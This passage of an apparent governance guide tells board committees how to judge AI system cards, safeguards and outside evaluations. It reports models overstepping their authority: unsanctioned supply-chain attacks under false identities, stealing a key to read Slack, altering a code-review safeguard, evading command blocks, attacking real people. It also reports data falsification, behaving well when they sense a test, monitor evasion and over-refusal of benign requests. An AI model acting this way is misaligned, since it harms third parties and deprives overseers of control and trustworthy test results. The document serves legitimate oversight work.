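OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. "Minimize" alone would suggest making the risk as small as possible, but "sufficiently" allows the company to stop earlier. The rule as written does not specify a probability. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra's safeguards met the standard. A director who wanted to challenge that conclusion would first have to get management to explain what safeguards would have fallen short.

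Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how much risk remains. It divides its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims and gives a degree of confidence for each. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm from it is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Such weak assurance about mitigation is acceptable only if the first claim is right, and listing the claims separately makes this easy to see. These claims are about the model's own actions, but a company could present its case on misuse in the same way.

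Anthropic doesn't attach numbers to its terms either, and calling the risk "low" doesn't settle what the company would do if it were higher. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode that the current version of Anthropic's scaling policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. OpenAI's rule is vaguer about how much risk remains, but clearer about what the company will do if safeguards are insufficient. OpenAI writes in a policy document that it will slow or stop systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard" when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk.

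Whoever applies the terms "sufficient", "low" and "unacceptable" has to decide what they mean, and at present that is mostly the developer. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block a release if they judged its risk unacceptable. This would give the final judgement to regulators, who have no product to sell, although they would still have to decide what "unacceptable" means.

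### The cost of blocking legitimate work

A model that refused every request would pass any test of whether it refuses harmful ones. OpenAI noted that some of the higher robustness scores of GPT-6 Luna, one of its smaller models, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

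OpenAI says in its overview of Astra's safety that the model handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. A director who read only the overview would miss that Astra refuses more harmless biology requests than Sol. In OpenAI's own test, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of benign biology requests, compared with 1.1% for Sol. SecureBio found a larger difference, with Astra's safeguarded version blocking 4.7% of benign requests and Sol's blocking 1%.

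Wrongly blocking even a small percentage of legitimate requests can affect a lot of people, because most users aren't attackers. Suppose that 100 out of every million biology requests are malicious. At the rates SecureBio measured, Astra would stop about 83 of them and block about 47,000 legitimate requests, or more than 500 for each harmful one stopped. The real number of legitimate requests blocked may be much lower, since everyday questions are probably easier to recognise as harmless than the ones in the test. Blocking them may also be justified if one of those 83 harmful requests could have contributed to an epidemic, but the committee should know roughly how many legitimate requests would be blocked for each harmful one stopped.

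In cybersecurity, blocking legitimate work can reduce safety. Defenders often need to write a small exploit to prove that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. A defender not yet in the programme therefore loses nearly all of this help, while some attackers may already have their own tools.

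OpenAI expected the safeguards at launch to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks or work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring also adds about 20% in computing overhead. The friction and the overhead both put pressure on management to loosen the safeguards after release, so a committee that approves them at one setting should find out who can change that setting.

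### What a committee can see that the public cannot

With the full safeguards report, a committee can compare the test scores with the threat scenarios. For example, if one scenario involves a patient attacker with many accounts, the committee can check whether anyone tested that kind of attack or whether the evidence consists mostly of single conversations.

The committee can also ask about individual successful attacks. Directors need to know how serious each one was, how long it took to find and whether it got past several layers of safeguards at once, but not how to repeat it. A summary from the testers would be enough, preferably with a chance to question them without management in the room.

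Some of the most useful information comes from the use of earlier models. OpenAI knows how many accounts it has banned for misuse, how long they were active before being banned, and how many users successfully appealed. Unlike the public test scores, these figures would show whether bans limit the number of attempts at misuse.

The jailbreaks that OpenAI found while searching for new methods deserve particular attention. The card reports that the company added protections and was still testing them against new and adapted attacks. The committee can ask for the result of each retest and the date it finished. If any retests were still running on launch day, OpenAI was relying on fixes it had not finished testing.

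## Judging whether the model stays within its authority

A model can take a misaligned action while working for an honest user, so a committee has to know what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI's capability tests showed that Astra could break into a hardened browser when experts told it to try, but not how often it would attack something on its own initiative.

A model's tendency to exceed its authority is harder to establish before release than its capability to do so. One well-documented success can prove the capability, but the tendency is how often the model does it, which varies with the situation. A model might respect every limit in thousands of easy tasks, then ignore one on a hard task after all the permitted methods have failed. Before launch, the developer can only guess how often customers will put the model in that position. Testers also can't encourage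 the model to break a rule, as they would in a capability test, because they need to measure what it does unprompted.

Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs an episode in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In simulations of that episode, six of seven models often continued the attack even though they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs even after the researchers added a section to its working notes telling it not to attack.

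### Three tests and their results

One way to measure a model's tendency to exceed its authority is to give it an opportunity to do so. OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. It picked the hardest problems and put a second flag in the infrastructure around the exercise, where the model had no permission to go. One hiding place was an internal store of software packages with a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator. Getting the second flag took real effort, but much less than solving the assigned problem.

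OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never took this shortcut, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident, which began with similar problems, and ran it without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

OpenAI also tested how the models respond when they are denied permission. In Codex, its coding tool, a second model called Auto-review can block a risky command and tell the model that issued it not to try anything similar. Each run started just after such a block. Astra never tried to get around the block, while Sol tried in 5% of runs, mostly by sending nearly the same command again. In 0.3% of runs, Sol exploited a gap in a badly configured version of Auto-review.

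Astra did less well when the barrier was an ordinary access error or a content restriction in its working environment. It looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and other controls might have stopped many of the attempts. But a director who heard only about Auto-review would think that Astra always stops when it is blocked.

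The third design is simulated deployment, OpenAI's replay of 54,218 past coding tasks. The automated monitor graded each model's final turn from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 and Sol 73 times. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra altered a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to reach customers.

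| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted temptation | Attacked in 55.4% | No attacks | Probably at least 75 |
| Blocked command | Tried to get around it in 5% | No attempts | Probably at least 286 |
| Replayed coding tasks | 73 serious flags (0.135%) | 34 serious flags (0.063%) | 54,218 |

The card's text gives only percentages for the temptation and blocked-command tests, but these imply a minimum number of runs. A single success rounds to 1.3% only if there were between 75 and 80 runs, and more successes would require more runs. By the same reasoning, Sol's 0.3% means at least 286 runs, and OpenAI probably ran Astra about as often. The true numbers may be much higher, so a committee should ask for them.

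The replayed tasks are the best of the three for estimating how often something will go wrong, because they are numerous and come from real work. But the counts of serious flags, 34 and 73, are small enough that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 69%. At a rate of 34 per 54,218 tasks, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

The replay also doesn't test what Astra would have done if it had handled the whole task, because other models wrote the earlier turns in each conversation. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from its customers'. Minor flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did. Those searches deserve a separate question from the committee, because a model that is good at hacking can do more with a stolen password. According to the card, Astra's reasoning is also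 harder to monitor than Sol's, so misconduct that the monitor missed could explain part of the drop in flags.

The results of OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces are consistent with those of the other three. In applications such as email and sales software, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of runs, compared with 18.8% for Sol. When OpenAI gave the models its standard policy on when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.0%, while Astra's fell only slightly, to 3.0%. Even with the policy, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of the relevant runs and leaked data in 4.5%. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks confusing, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

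### What zero failures can prove

The number of runs determines how much Astra's zeros on the planted temptations and blocked commands prove, even though they look like the strongest results in the chapter.

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it gets through n runs without misbehaving is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

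(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n runs with no failures, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 300 clean runs, which is close to the minimum for the blocked-command test, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If customers then used the model a million times in similar situations, anywhere from zero to 10,000 failures would be consistent with the test result. To lower the limit to one failure in a million uses, the developer would need about three million clean runs.

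A model can also pass such a test despite having a serious failure rate. If it misbehaves once in every 1,000 uses, it has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰). At that rate, customers would see about 1,000 failures per million uses.

For the planted temptations, 75 runs would give a limit of about 4%. There may well have been more runs, since OpenAI also reports that Astra "arguably" tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on the same exercise, which would require at least 400 runs and put the limit below 1%. On the replayed tasks, neither model received a flag at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 tasks, the limit is much lower, at about 55 per million, provided that the monitor would have recognised such an action.

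### When the tests don't resemble the use

Even these limits hold only if the test runs are a fair sample of the uses the committee cares about. Suppose that 1% of real uses involve a situation missing from the test, and the model misbehaves in a tenth of those uses. The model would then fail 1,000 times per million uses, and the test would not reveal any of these failures, however many times the developer ran it.

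Repeating similar runs doesn't help much either. The planted-temptation test has only two hiding places for the extra flag. A thousand runs would measure precisely how Astra behaves around those two, but would still sample only two kinds of temptation. OpenAI acknowledges that the test provides limited evidence about other tasks.

Apollo Research's results show how much a small change in the situation can matter. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether it falsified data. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper limit on the true rate at 0.015% by the rule of three. Without that explanation, in the ordinary version of the task, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, about 11 times that limit. Someone who had seen only the first result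 could have been very confident in an estimate that was far too low for the ordinary task.

Astra still did far better than Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. But Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because Apollo had only a short time with the model and Astra's reasoning often included statements that it was probably in a test.

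### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for tests of tendency, because if the model recognises a test and behaves well, the developer may wrongly assume that it behaves the same way in ordinary use.

OpenAI looks for evaluation awareness by having a monitor read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra showed signs of awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Apollo found much higher rates in its own tests, reaching 50.6% for Astra at the highest reasoning setting.

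One check is to remove the cases where the model showed awareness and compare the rest. OpenAI did this for the replayed tasks, excluding every task on which either model had shown awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. This is fairly good evidence that open suspicion doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though it can't rule out suspicion that Astra never put into words.

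OpenAI also measured how realistic the replay was. It showed Sol pairs of conversations, one real and one with a turn that Astra had produced in the simulation, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the simulation was convincing but not perfect. OpenAI considers this more informative than the awareness rates, because the original conversations came from a mix of models. But the test measures whether Sol can spot the simulation when reading the conversations, and Astra might notice different things while taking part in one.

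For some tests, OpenAI also tried to judge whether awareness had affected the model's behaviour. It calls reasoning about grading or monitoring "metagaming", and calls it "oversight gaming" if the model also appears to act on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. In the planted-temptation test, Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the assigned problem was deliberately impossible, which doesn't necessarily mean it had found the trap. Sol also reasoned about the trap itself. The monitor is interpreting what the model wrote, and OpenAI says the monitor's judgement doesn't establish cause.

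The problem may be growing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as the earlier Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. At a minimum, when awareness has risen, a committee shouldn't assume from the same score that the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

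### AISI's test of Astra

AISI's result was much more worrying than OpenAI's. AISI tested Astra for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that the real target depends on. It had seen this behaviour in its own July incident, during an exercise with seven models and 122 runs.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 100 simulated scenarios, each run five times. Each scenario gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge and a list of networks it was allowed to attack. The public internet wasn't on the list, but internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Other language models simulated every system and person Astra dealt with, so it couldn't harm anyone.

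In a typical attack, Astra noticed that part of the target's software matched a real open-source project and decided to insert malicious code into that project. It created a false identity and contacted the volunteer who maintained the software, sometimes making useful contributions first to gain trust. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, although AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Many runs ended while the model was still trying to open an account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

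AISI also examined what Astra did when unsure of its authority. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The only reply Astra got was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic.

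Asking for permission helps, but not if the model treats any reply as approval. Companies often leave agents working overnight, when nobody is there to answer. A committee could reasonably ask what message the product sends the model when nobody answers, since changing that message may be one of the easiest safeguards to add.

### Why the reported rates differ

A director who followed the press and read the system card would have seen two different rates for the same behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, which Souly and colleagues round to 29% and 6%. But the system card's summary of AISI's work reports 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%.

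The number of runs can't explain this, because 100 scenarios run five times each also come to about 500. The most likely explanation is that the card used an earlier version of the test. OpenAI published the card on 3 September, and AISI published its findings on 28 September. Souly and colleagues had made the simulation more realistic after earlier testing, for example by letting the model that ran it go back and correct mistakes Astra had noticed. The permission figures also differ. The card reports that Astra went ahead after only automated replies in 27% of cases, while the later report says it treated such a reply as permission in 44%.

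The two versions may also have counted attacks differently, since it isn't clear from the card which stage a run had to reach to be counted among the 60. A comparison between Astra and Sol should use 29.2% and 6.3%, which come from the same test. Comparing the card's 12% with Sol's 6.3% would make Astra look only about twice as likely to attack, when it was more than four times as likely in AISI's comparison.

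Clearer instructions help a lot, but they don't stop every attack. When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. These runs came only from the ten most troublesome scenarios, which is why the starting rate is 52% instead of 29%. Astra still attacked in 8% of the runs from these ten scenarios after AISI had told it where the limits were. The card reports a similar drop in the earlier test, from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500.

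### How Astra can be better aligned and still attack more often

OpenAI's claim that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol covers only the situations OpenAI tested. AISI tested a different situation, and Astra can do better than Sol in most situations but worse in that one. For a model that can break into hardened systems, that one situation could matter more than all the others.

How clearly the limits were stated explains part of the difference. In the Auto-review test, Astra had just received an explicit refusal, and it complied every time. AISI's scenarios listed what Astra could attack without saying that everything else was off limits, and Astra sometimes reasoned that nobody had forbidden the attack. The steep fall after AISI added one sentence supports this explanation. It can't be the full explanation, though, because Astra left the planted targets alone in OpenAI's temptation test,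 where nobody had explicitly forbidden them.

OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on traps of this kind, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. That training may have taught Astra to leave the test's own infrastructure alone but not a stranger's software project, which would explain both results.

Differences in capability could also explain some of the gap with Sol. To reach the last stage of the attack, a model has to create an account, get past automated checks and write convincing malicious code. A less capable model with the same tendency to attack would reach that stage less often. AISI's 29% therefore reflects both tendency and ability. This gives a committee little reassurance, because customers will get both in the same model.

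The most important doubt about AISI's result concerns simulation awareness. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real and sometimes spotted genuine errors in the simulation. This awareness could make the model look better than it is in OpenAI's tests, because it behaves well for the examiner, but worse than it is in AISI's test, because an attack on imaginary people harms nobody. Souly and colleagues think simulation awareness may have driven some of Astra's attacks, but they still consider the behaviour concerning.

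There is good reason not to dismiss the result on these grounds. If a model is prepared to attack whenever it thinks nobody real is involved, its safety depends on never mistaking real people for simulated ones. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often supported this belief with bad arguments. For example, it inferred that a maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files.

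AISI ran the test without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. In a separate test, it found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. The committee should next find out whether OpenAI repeated AISI's scenarios with every safeguard switched on and, if so, how often an attack got through. Without that result, the argument for release depends on safeguards that nobody has tested against the worst behaviour an outside evaluator found.

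OpenAI's short safety overview doesn't mention AISI's finding, which appears only in the full card's alignment chapter. A director who relied on the overview would have missed the main evidence against the claim that Astra is better aligned.

### Claude Opus 5.5

A clean result, such as that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, raises the same difficulty. When Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models in their reconstruction of the July incident, Opus 5.5 was the only one that produced no attacks to analyse. Four other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people.

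After reading the transcripts, the researchers thought that part of this large apparent improvement might come from Opus 5.5 suspecting more often that its alignment was being tested. That suspicion generally led models not to attack. The improvement could therefore be smaller in ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

The result doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is better aligned than Astra. The researchers left Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the outcome. Astra's 29% comes from a different test, AISI's set of 100 scenarios, so it isn't comparable with Opus 5.5's clean record in a reconstruction of one incident.

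A committee reviewing Anthropic's alignment assessment for Opus 5.5 would learn more from a breakdown of the clean runs than from the total. If the model expressed suspicion in most of them, the rule of three should use only the remaining runs. For example, if 240 of 300 clean runs showed suspicion, n would be 60 and the upper limit would rise from 1% to 5%. Even 5% could be too low, because the model may have been suspicious in some of the 60 runs without expressing it.

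## What outside evaluators and auditors can confirm

AISI found a weakness in Astra that OpenAI's own tests had missed. But AISI tested only the model, so its result can't show whether the rest of the system card is accurate, or whether OpenAI followed its own rules when it released Astra. Those questions require different kinds of checks, though people often call all of them "independent evaluation".

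| Activity | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | What one version did under the test conditions | How another version behaves, or whether the company's procedures work |
| Reviewing the developer's report | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in the report | Whether that evidence is accurate and complete |
| Auditing the developer against its own rules | Whether staff did what the company had promised | Whether the rules are good enough |
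| Government testing before release | Whether officials found the threats they looked for | Whether the model is safe in other respects |

### Testing the model

Astra's outside testers worked on quite different terms, and OpenAI published only some of them.

| Evaluator | Version | Time | Safeguards | Extra access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Pre-release, helpful-only and two safeguarded versions | Not given | Classifiers off for capability tests | The helpful-only version |
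| Irregular | Not given | Not given | Not given | None mentioned |
| Apollo Research | Near-final | Three days | Not given | Astra's chain of thought, for two days |
| AISI | Not given | "Limited" for its monitoring tests | Cyber classifiers off in the supply-chain test | Astra's chain of thought |

An outside test can show that a developer's figure is roughly right. SecureBio supplied the virology questions that OpenAI uses, and it also ran what appears to be the same test. OpenAI's scores for Astra, with and without an adjustment for refusals, imply that the model refused about 7% of the questions. Excluding those questions would make OpenAI's score about 60%. SecureBio also excludes refusals, and its score was 57.8%. With only about 320 questions, chance could easily explain the difference, as could testing a different checkpoint.

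Limited access can leave a tester unable to answer the main question. AISI wanted to know whether a monitor reading Astra's reasoning could catch it misbehaving. Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. This ability might help Astra hide something. But AISI didn't finish its tests of Astra working through tasks with tools, so it made no claim about whether Astra evades monitors. Apollo couldn't read Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

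In its accounts of these tests, OpenAI doesn't say who paid for them or whether the evaluators needed approval to publish. AISI and Irregular have published their own accounts, but AISI's came out 25 days after the launch. A committee that wants to read an evaluator's own account before making its decision has to ask for it.

### Reviewing the developer's report

A reviewer of a developer's report starts from the report's argument instead of the model. METR has worked on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio has a narrow assignment and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, though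 it did publish a pilot review of the previous report.

A good outside reviewer would probably have noticed that the Astra card is inconsistent about which threshold the debugging score fell below. But the reviewer would need the internal threshold to work out which version was right, and couldn't tell from the card alone whether OpenAI had left out a bad result.

The approval rule also makes it hard to tell why a review hasn't been published. The reviewer may still be working, or Anthropic may have refused permission. Directors should get the review whether or not Anthropic allows its publication.

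### Government testing before release

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for federal officials to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days. Press accounts differ on the timing. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) puts the vetting before public release, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* puts it before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, which may be weeks earlier.

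GPT-5.6 Sol is the best-documented case. OpenAI presented its plans and the model's capabilities to the government, then agreed to limit the first release to about 20 customers the administration had approved. Neither account describes which checkpoint the officials saw, what tests they ran or what they found. The main text of Astra's system card describes tests by AISI, a British government body, but none by a US agency.

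Officials may know things that private testers don't, such as which flaws foreign hackers are already looking for. But others can't easily use a government decision if the evidence for it isn't published. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a government directive barring foreign nationals from using them. The Los Angeles Times reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models. Outsiders can't tell whether the government had better evidence.

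A director can conclude very little from hearing that "the government had the model for 30 days." Officials who raised no objection may have tested the model thoroughly, or they may have run out of time. The process is also voluntary and was still incomplete in June, so a committee can't assume the next model will go through it.

### Is the tested model the one that ships?

Most outside testers use a model through an API, which lets them send it requests and receive answers. They can't see which set of weights, the numbers that training produces, generated those answers. OpenAI described the near-final version Apollo tested as "representative" of Astra, but Apollo would have had difficulty checking this from outside. Two products with identical weights can also behave differently if their instructions, classifiers or reasoning settings differ.

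A model may change after launch. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it first released.

A cryptographic hash can show whether the released model has the same weights as the one evaluators tested. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different string. The developer could record the hash of the weights that each evaluator tested, and someone with inside access could compare it with the hash of the released weights. If the hashes differ, the change could still be harmless, such as compressing the model so that it costs less to run. The developer would also have to record the instructions and classifiers, since a hash of the weights doesn't cover them.

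Evaluators can also repeat their tests on the public product, which would catch a large change but could miss a small one. For example, if SecureBio tried 500 requests before release and 500 new ones afterwards, a difference of less than about five percentage points from Astra's earlier refusal rate of 82.9% could be due to chance.

Repeating a test is much less useful for rare behaviour. Even if Astra's 0.17% rate of falsifying data in Apollo's test doubled, 300 new runs would produce only about one case. Nobody outside OpenAI can use the public product to repeat a test of the helpful-only model, because OpenAI doesn't release that version.

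Matching the two versions still wouldn't cover risks that arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Evaluators need access to the company as well as the model to check these procedures.

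### Auditing a developer against its own rules

An auditor compares what a company did with what it promised to do. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could check whether the Safety Advisory Group received the safeguards report before making its recommendation, and whether the jailbreak tests had finished by then. But the auditor would struggle to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk, because OpenAI hasn't said what would count as insufficient.

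Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments made it hard to determine whether companies had kept them. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Some had also weakened their commitments without clear justification, so an auditor would first have to establish which version of the rules applied on the day of the decision.

Mascellino reports that under the White House Accord, an independent "external auditor or evaluator" should assess whether a company's controls are working. Because the wording allows either, a company might hire a firm to test its model for a week and count that as the third layer, even if nobody had checked whether staff followed the company's procedures.

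Illinois has a framework similar to California's and is due to add annual audits from 2028. An annual audit can reveal that a company keeps skipping a step, but it will often come too late to affect a particular launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Astra in September, so a year-end audit would have covered both models after their release.

California's approach includes a registry of auditors. A committee can use it to find candidates, but how much weight a listing deserves depends on what the state requires of listed auditors. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

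### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The details took longer to work out, and Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that both companies had sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations.

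Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. It has also set up two lower tiers of access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each evaluator "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

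| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | No end date announced | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |

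Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. It encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But if an employee describes a problem that left no written record, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them. Apollo could disclose only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

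Apollo's assessment is fairly close to an audit because it will check four specific claims: that training didn't give the models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's control, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about detection could well be wrong for Astra. In the coding version of OpenAI's test of hidden underperformance, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught no cases. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also sees the model's actions, caught 2.1%. Astra was given explicit instructions in those tests, so Apollo may reach a different conclusion about what it does unprompted. It is still a good sign that OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders check a claim that its own evidence casts doubt on.

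### Can these evaluators do the job?

Developers choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry about losing its access. Anthropic has tried to limit this by requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. That helps, but METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's hardware, and the Accord doesn't require the company to keep it there. A board committee could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluator itself and requiring management to get the committee's consent before ending the contract. The audit committees of listed US companies already appoint and oversee their financial auditors.

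Frontier AI audits also have no agreed standard, so two firms could examine the same company and reach different conclusions because they checked different things. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims, borrowing from audits in other high-stakes industries. This would make reports easier to compare if developers made similar claims. But a developer that chooses its own claims can avoid the difficult ones, so a committee should look for risks that the claims don't cover.

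The small number of qualified people is harder to fix. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Apollo's six people will have 24 person-months at OpenAI, or about six person-months per claim. That may be enough to examine a few claims well, but not to audit the whole company.

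The same few organisations keep reappearing as outside evaluators. METR and SecureBio both work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo tested Astra before launch and will now assess whether strong tests elicit subversion, which may involve judging its own earlier work. The shortage of evaluators is a good reason to train more of them and to keep each assignment narrow. Outside evaluation is still worthwhile, because without it only developers would check their own models.

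Giving outsiders this much access also creates a security risk. Anthropic withholds its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that METR's team works under binding agreements and separately from its METR colleagues, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This separation makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents the team from asking those colleagues to check a surprising result. To judge the risk, an evaluator may also need some of the information that a developer most wants to protect, such as how it trained the model.

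### Meeting the committee without management

An auditor should be able to speak to the board committee without executives present. The auditor relies on those executives for documents, computing power and interviews, and may soften a criticism in front of them. Directors can also ask questions that would be awkward in front of executives, such as whether anyone delayed access to a checkpoint or pressed the auditor to change any wording.

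The New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of listed companies to meet separately with their outside auditors. Under the Accord, a board committee receives the auditors' reports, but Mascellino's account of it doesn't mention private meetings.

Private meetings would be especially useful under terms like Apollo's. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some evidence from the public, but most don't apply to directors, who have a duty to protect the company's confidential information. The committee could learn what the redacted evidence was, and what employees had described but OpenAI had declined to confirm. The contract should state that the auditor may report all of this to the committee and may request a meeting without going through management. Otherwise, an evaluator who found a serious problem in the week before a launch could have to rely on the people who want to launch to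 tell the committee.

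## Deciding to release, restrict, delay or withhold a model

A review committee can choose to release a model to everyone, offer it to fewer people, release it on conditions, delay it or withhold it. Each option depends on a different claim about safety, so evidence that justifies one may be too weak for another.

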